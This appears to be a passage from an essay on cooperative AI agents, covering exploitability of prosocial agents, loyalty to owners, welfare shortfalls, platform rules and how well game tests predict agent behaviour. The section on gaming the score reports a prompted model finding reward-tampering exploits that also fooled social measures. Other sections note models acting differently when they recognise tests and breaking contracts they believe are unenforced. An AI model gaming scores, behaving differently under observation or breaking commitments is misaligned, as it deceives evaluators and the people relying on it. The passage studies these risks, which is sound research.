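Prosocial agents are easy to exploit. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, mutual cooperation requires a λ of at least 2. Against an opponent who is certain to defect, an agent gets 5λ from cooperating and 1 + 2λ from defecting, so it cooperates whenever λ is above ⅓. Any agent prosocial enough to sustain mutual cooperation will therefore also cooperate with a defector, receiving a payoff of 0 while the defector receives 5.

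Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a single selfish agent can make cooperation collapse. They suggest that agents could inspect each other's code for prosocial goals before working together. Until such checks exist, an owner who deploys a prosocial agent takes a risk that a selfish competitor avoids.

Rules can also achieve a lot with selfish agents. Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, simulated a market of 18 agents, each told to maximise only its own utility. Each agent made one of three goods and needed the other two. A unit cost 1 to make and was worth 3 to an agent that needed it, but a trader could take its partner's goods and deliver nothing.

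The best of the eight arrangements tested was a mediator that completed trades for agents that delegated to it. The researchers then wrote six versions of a prompt for hostile traders. The most damaging cut honest agents' utility by 13.3%, but trade never collapsed. Ng and Shen define robustness as keeping honest agents' utility positive, so a system can meet their definition and still remain below the optimum.

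### Loyalty to the owner

People who hire a lawyer or a broker expect their own interests to come first. An agent that cared only about the players' total welfare would serve its owner badly. If a counterpart offered it 1 unit out of 10, it would accept, because refusing would leave both players with nothing. Owners would abandon such agents for more selfish ones.

But loyalty has limits for people too. A lawyer may press a client's case hard but may not forge evidence. It also matters whether the people who lose have someone acting for them. The rival fleet has an agent to defend its share and the village does not. An agent could therefore ignore the rival's payoff in bargaining and still give weight w to the village's. If its partner is modest, turning greedy would raise its owner's payoff by 3 and lower the village's by 4, so the agent stays modest whenever w is above ¾.

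This agent is harder to exploit than one that values the total. A selfish rival could take 6 every time, but a modest demand always earns 3, the most anyone can get against a greedy opponent. The owner does give up the extra 3 that greed would earn against a modest rival. The case for imposing this loss is much stronger when the people it protects have no agent of their own.

### Losses to competitors

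Ordinary competition hurts rivals too. Suppose one firm is alone in the market from the section on collusion. It makes 6 units, charges 6 for each and earns 36. If a second firm enters and they compete, each earns 16. The first firm loses 20, but the entrant gains 16 and the buyers gain 14, so total welfare rises by 10. A rule that counted every loss to a rival against an agent would discourage this entry. A rule based on the all-parties shortfall would not, because entry lowers that shortfall from 18 to 8.

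Entry can also be wasteful. If the second firm had to spend 12 on a factory, it would still make a profit of 4, but total welfare would be 2 lower than before it entered. Some of the entrant's revenue comes from sales it takes from the first firm, which create no new value. So a rival's loss doesn't show whether competition did any damage. That depends on total welfare, including the effect on buyers and the cost of competing.

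### Who bears the loss

Total welfare can rise even when someone is made worse off. Suppose a catch would earn a fleet 5 and cost a village 4. The total rises by 1, so an agent that leaves the fish has a shortfall of 1, and an agent that takes them has none. Judged by the shortfall alone, sparing the village is a mistake. Economists sometimes answer that the fleet could pay the village 4 and still be better off, but if the fleet doesn't pay, the village is still 4 worse off.

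Huang and colleagues avoid this problem in their tests because the outcome with the highest total welfare is also the fairest. In other settings, a high total can be unfairly shared. Tewolde and colleagues, for example, cite research on contracts that rule out every equilibrium with a low total but can leave welfare unequally divided.

One could give poorer parties a higher weight, although choosing the weights requires comparing gains between people. Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, suggest adding requirements to the total, such as leaving nobody worse off or penalizing large individual losses. Under the requirement that nobody ends up worse off, the fleet could take the catch only if it paid the village at least 4.

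### The people who set the rules

Madmon and Tennenholtz apply the remedy when owners choose their agents, before the agents act. They treat this choice as a game between owners, in which each owner's best choice depends on the others'. In their example, two owners each choose between a strong, expensive model and a cheap one for a contract negotiation. The second owner can also strengthen its bargaining position by adding a tool that looks up market prices.

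| Agents deployed | Owner 1 | Owner 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cheap, with the tool | 3.90 | 3.90 | 7.80 |
| Both strong, without the tool | 3.91 | 4.23 | 8.14 |
| Both cheap, without the tool | 4.62 | 3.85 | 8.47 |

The first row is the only equilibrium if owners choose freely. If the platform bans the tool, the equilibrium becomes the last row, which has the highest total of any combination. The ban removes a shortfall of 0.67 without changing what any agent wants, though it leaves the second owner slightly worse off.

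Madmon and Tennenholtz also used data from bargaining between 13 older language models. Restricting both owners to Google's Gemini models raised total welfare by 11%, but only if the platform also excluded Gemini 1.5 Flash. With that model included, the game had a second equilibrium that was worse than no restriction. Paying owners to follow recommendations raised welfare by 30%, at a cost of about 10% of the original total.

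These examples support holding platforms responsible for losses they could easily prevent. Agents may still be responsible too, because some settings have no rule-setter and several parties can be responsible for the same loss. A rule-setter also has to decide whose welfare to count. Madmon and Tennenholtz note that their interventions could hurt companies outside the modelled game, such as toolmakers, and propose including those companies as players. They also acknowledge that a badly chosen intervention could do more harm than leaving the market alone.

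### Gaming the score

If buyers choose agents by a published welfare score, developers have a reason to raise the score by any means. One way is to shift losses onto people the score doesn't count, as a greedy fleet does to the village.

Agents might also tamper with the measurement. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) studied language models that write strategies for social dilemmas. When the researchers prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to attack the test environment, it found five ways. Some attacks raised the reward up to 59-fold and also improved the measures of social outcomes, so those measures would not have exposed the cheating. The paper found no such exploits without that prompt.

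The same study found that social measures are useful as feedback. In two games, two models did at least as well when they saw these measures as when they saw only a reward. An agent might game any score, including its owner's profit, but testers can reduce that risk by calculating payoffs outside the agent's reach. A score that ignores outsiders is itself flawed, and better security would not fix it.

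### Falling short and doing harm

Even an accurate shortfall may not measure harm. Harming people usually means making them worse off, whereas a shortfall also includes benefits that nobody gave them. In a 2012 example from the philosopher Ben Bradley, Batman buys golf clubs for Robin and then keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, but Batman doesn't seem to have harmed him.

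Harm depends on the baseline, so the table compares four baselines for two groups, a village and the buyers from a two-firm cartel. In the village's case, only fleet 1 is greedy, which leaves the village with 2. In the cartel case, the buyers gain 18. The absence row assumes that without fleet 1, fleet 2 would catch 6 and the village would get 6.

| Baseline | Change for the village | Change for the buyers |
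|---|---|---|
| All-parties optimum | −4 | −54 |
| Competitive (Nash) outcome | 0 | −14 |
| Disagreement between the fleets or firms | +4 | −14 |
| Absence of one fleet or firm | −4 | 0 |

The optimum is too demanding a test of harm in the market. It requires a price of zero, so even competing firms leave the buyers 40 short of it. A firm doesn't harm its customers just by charging for its product.

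The competitive outcome is a good baseline for the market example, where it isolates the 14 that the buyers lose to the cartel, but not for the lake example, where it leaves out the harm the greedy fleet does (see the section on collusion).

With disagreement as the baseline, the village appears to gain 4 because the fleets did not fight. An agent could then look generous by threatening damage and not carrying it out. This baseline works better between a buyer and a seller who can walk away with what they already had. If an agent refuses a deal worth 1 to its owner and 5 to the other side, it has harmed nobody by this test, but it has still failed both of them, and the shortfall of 6 measures that failure.

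Comparing the outcome with what would have happened without the agent counts the village's loss as harm, but it implies that neither cartel member harmed the buyers. If either firm had never existed, the other would have been a monopolist charging the same price, and the buyers would still have gained 18. This comparison also treats ordinary competition as harm. Fleet 2 would have caught 6 alone, so it catches 3 less even if fleet 1 fishes modestly.

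None of the four baselines gives a sensible answer for both the village and the buyers. For the lake, the baseline should be the catch the village is entitled to expect, which depends on rights or custom and can't be calculated from the payoffs. Measuring a shortfall doesn't require a judgement about entitlement, so a shortfall can't establish that an agent wronged anyone.

### What play in games says about deployed agents

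Judging an agent also requires evidence of how it will behave, and much of that evidence comes from simple games. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, an essay by Cecilia Elena Tilli, argues that cooperation in such games is a poor guide to behaviour in the real world, for four reasons:

- Simple games leave out too much, while in complex ones it is hard to separate cooperativeness from general reasoning ability.
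- Small changes in wording affect what models do, and the classic games probably appear in their training data.
- A model may cooperate because it is bad at pursuing its goal, which could be falsely reassuring.
- A model may recognise a test and behave differently.

A small experiment by Huang and colleagues supports the concern that beliefs about the setting matter. They gave Grok 4.1 Fast identical contracts and changed only whether the prompt said anyone would enforce them. In single-round games, the model broke the contract 4% of the time when it expected enforcement and 27% when it did not. In GovSim, the rates were 51% and 85%. The GovSim contract limited each agent to 3 tonnes, far below the sustainable 10, so many violations may have done no damage.

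Tilli proposes testing the properties that produce cooperation instead of cooperation itself. Researchers would separately study how each property affects the outcome of interactions and how much of it a given agent has. The essay lists 27 properties, including altruism, trustworthiness and resistance to exploitation. It distinguishes *capabilities*, what an agent can do, from *propensities*, what it tends to do. For example, an agent may be able to deceive but rarely do so. Testing a property with many different tasks should make it easier to separate from the effects of wording and reasoning ability.

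The concern about incompetent cooperation is weaker for recent models. When told to maximise their points, most of those in CoopEval found the selfish strategy and used it almost every time. The other three concerns remain, and they can affect tests of single properties too. Huang and colleagues estimated λ from how models played without contracts or special instructions. It was close to zero for four of the five models and at least 4.1 for GPT-4o. Gemma 4 31B, with an estimated λ of 0, never reached the optimum in the Prisoner's Dilemma with hidden effort when there was no contract. It reached the optimum every time with an unenforced contract, which a purely self-interested agent would have ignored. Altruism alone would not have predicted this, but a separate test of whether the model keeps its promises might have.

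Propensities can also change with training. The Cooperative AI Foundation essay warns that current models' propensities come mainly from training to be helpful and harmless, so they provide little evidence about future agents built for other purposes. The essay still supports using simulated games to check predictions. For instance, if tests indicate that an agent gives the village's payoff a weight above ¾, its demand should stay modest in the game with a yield of 10. A greedy demand would show that the tests had missed something.
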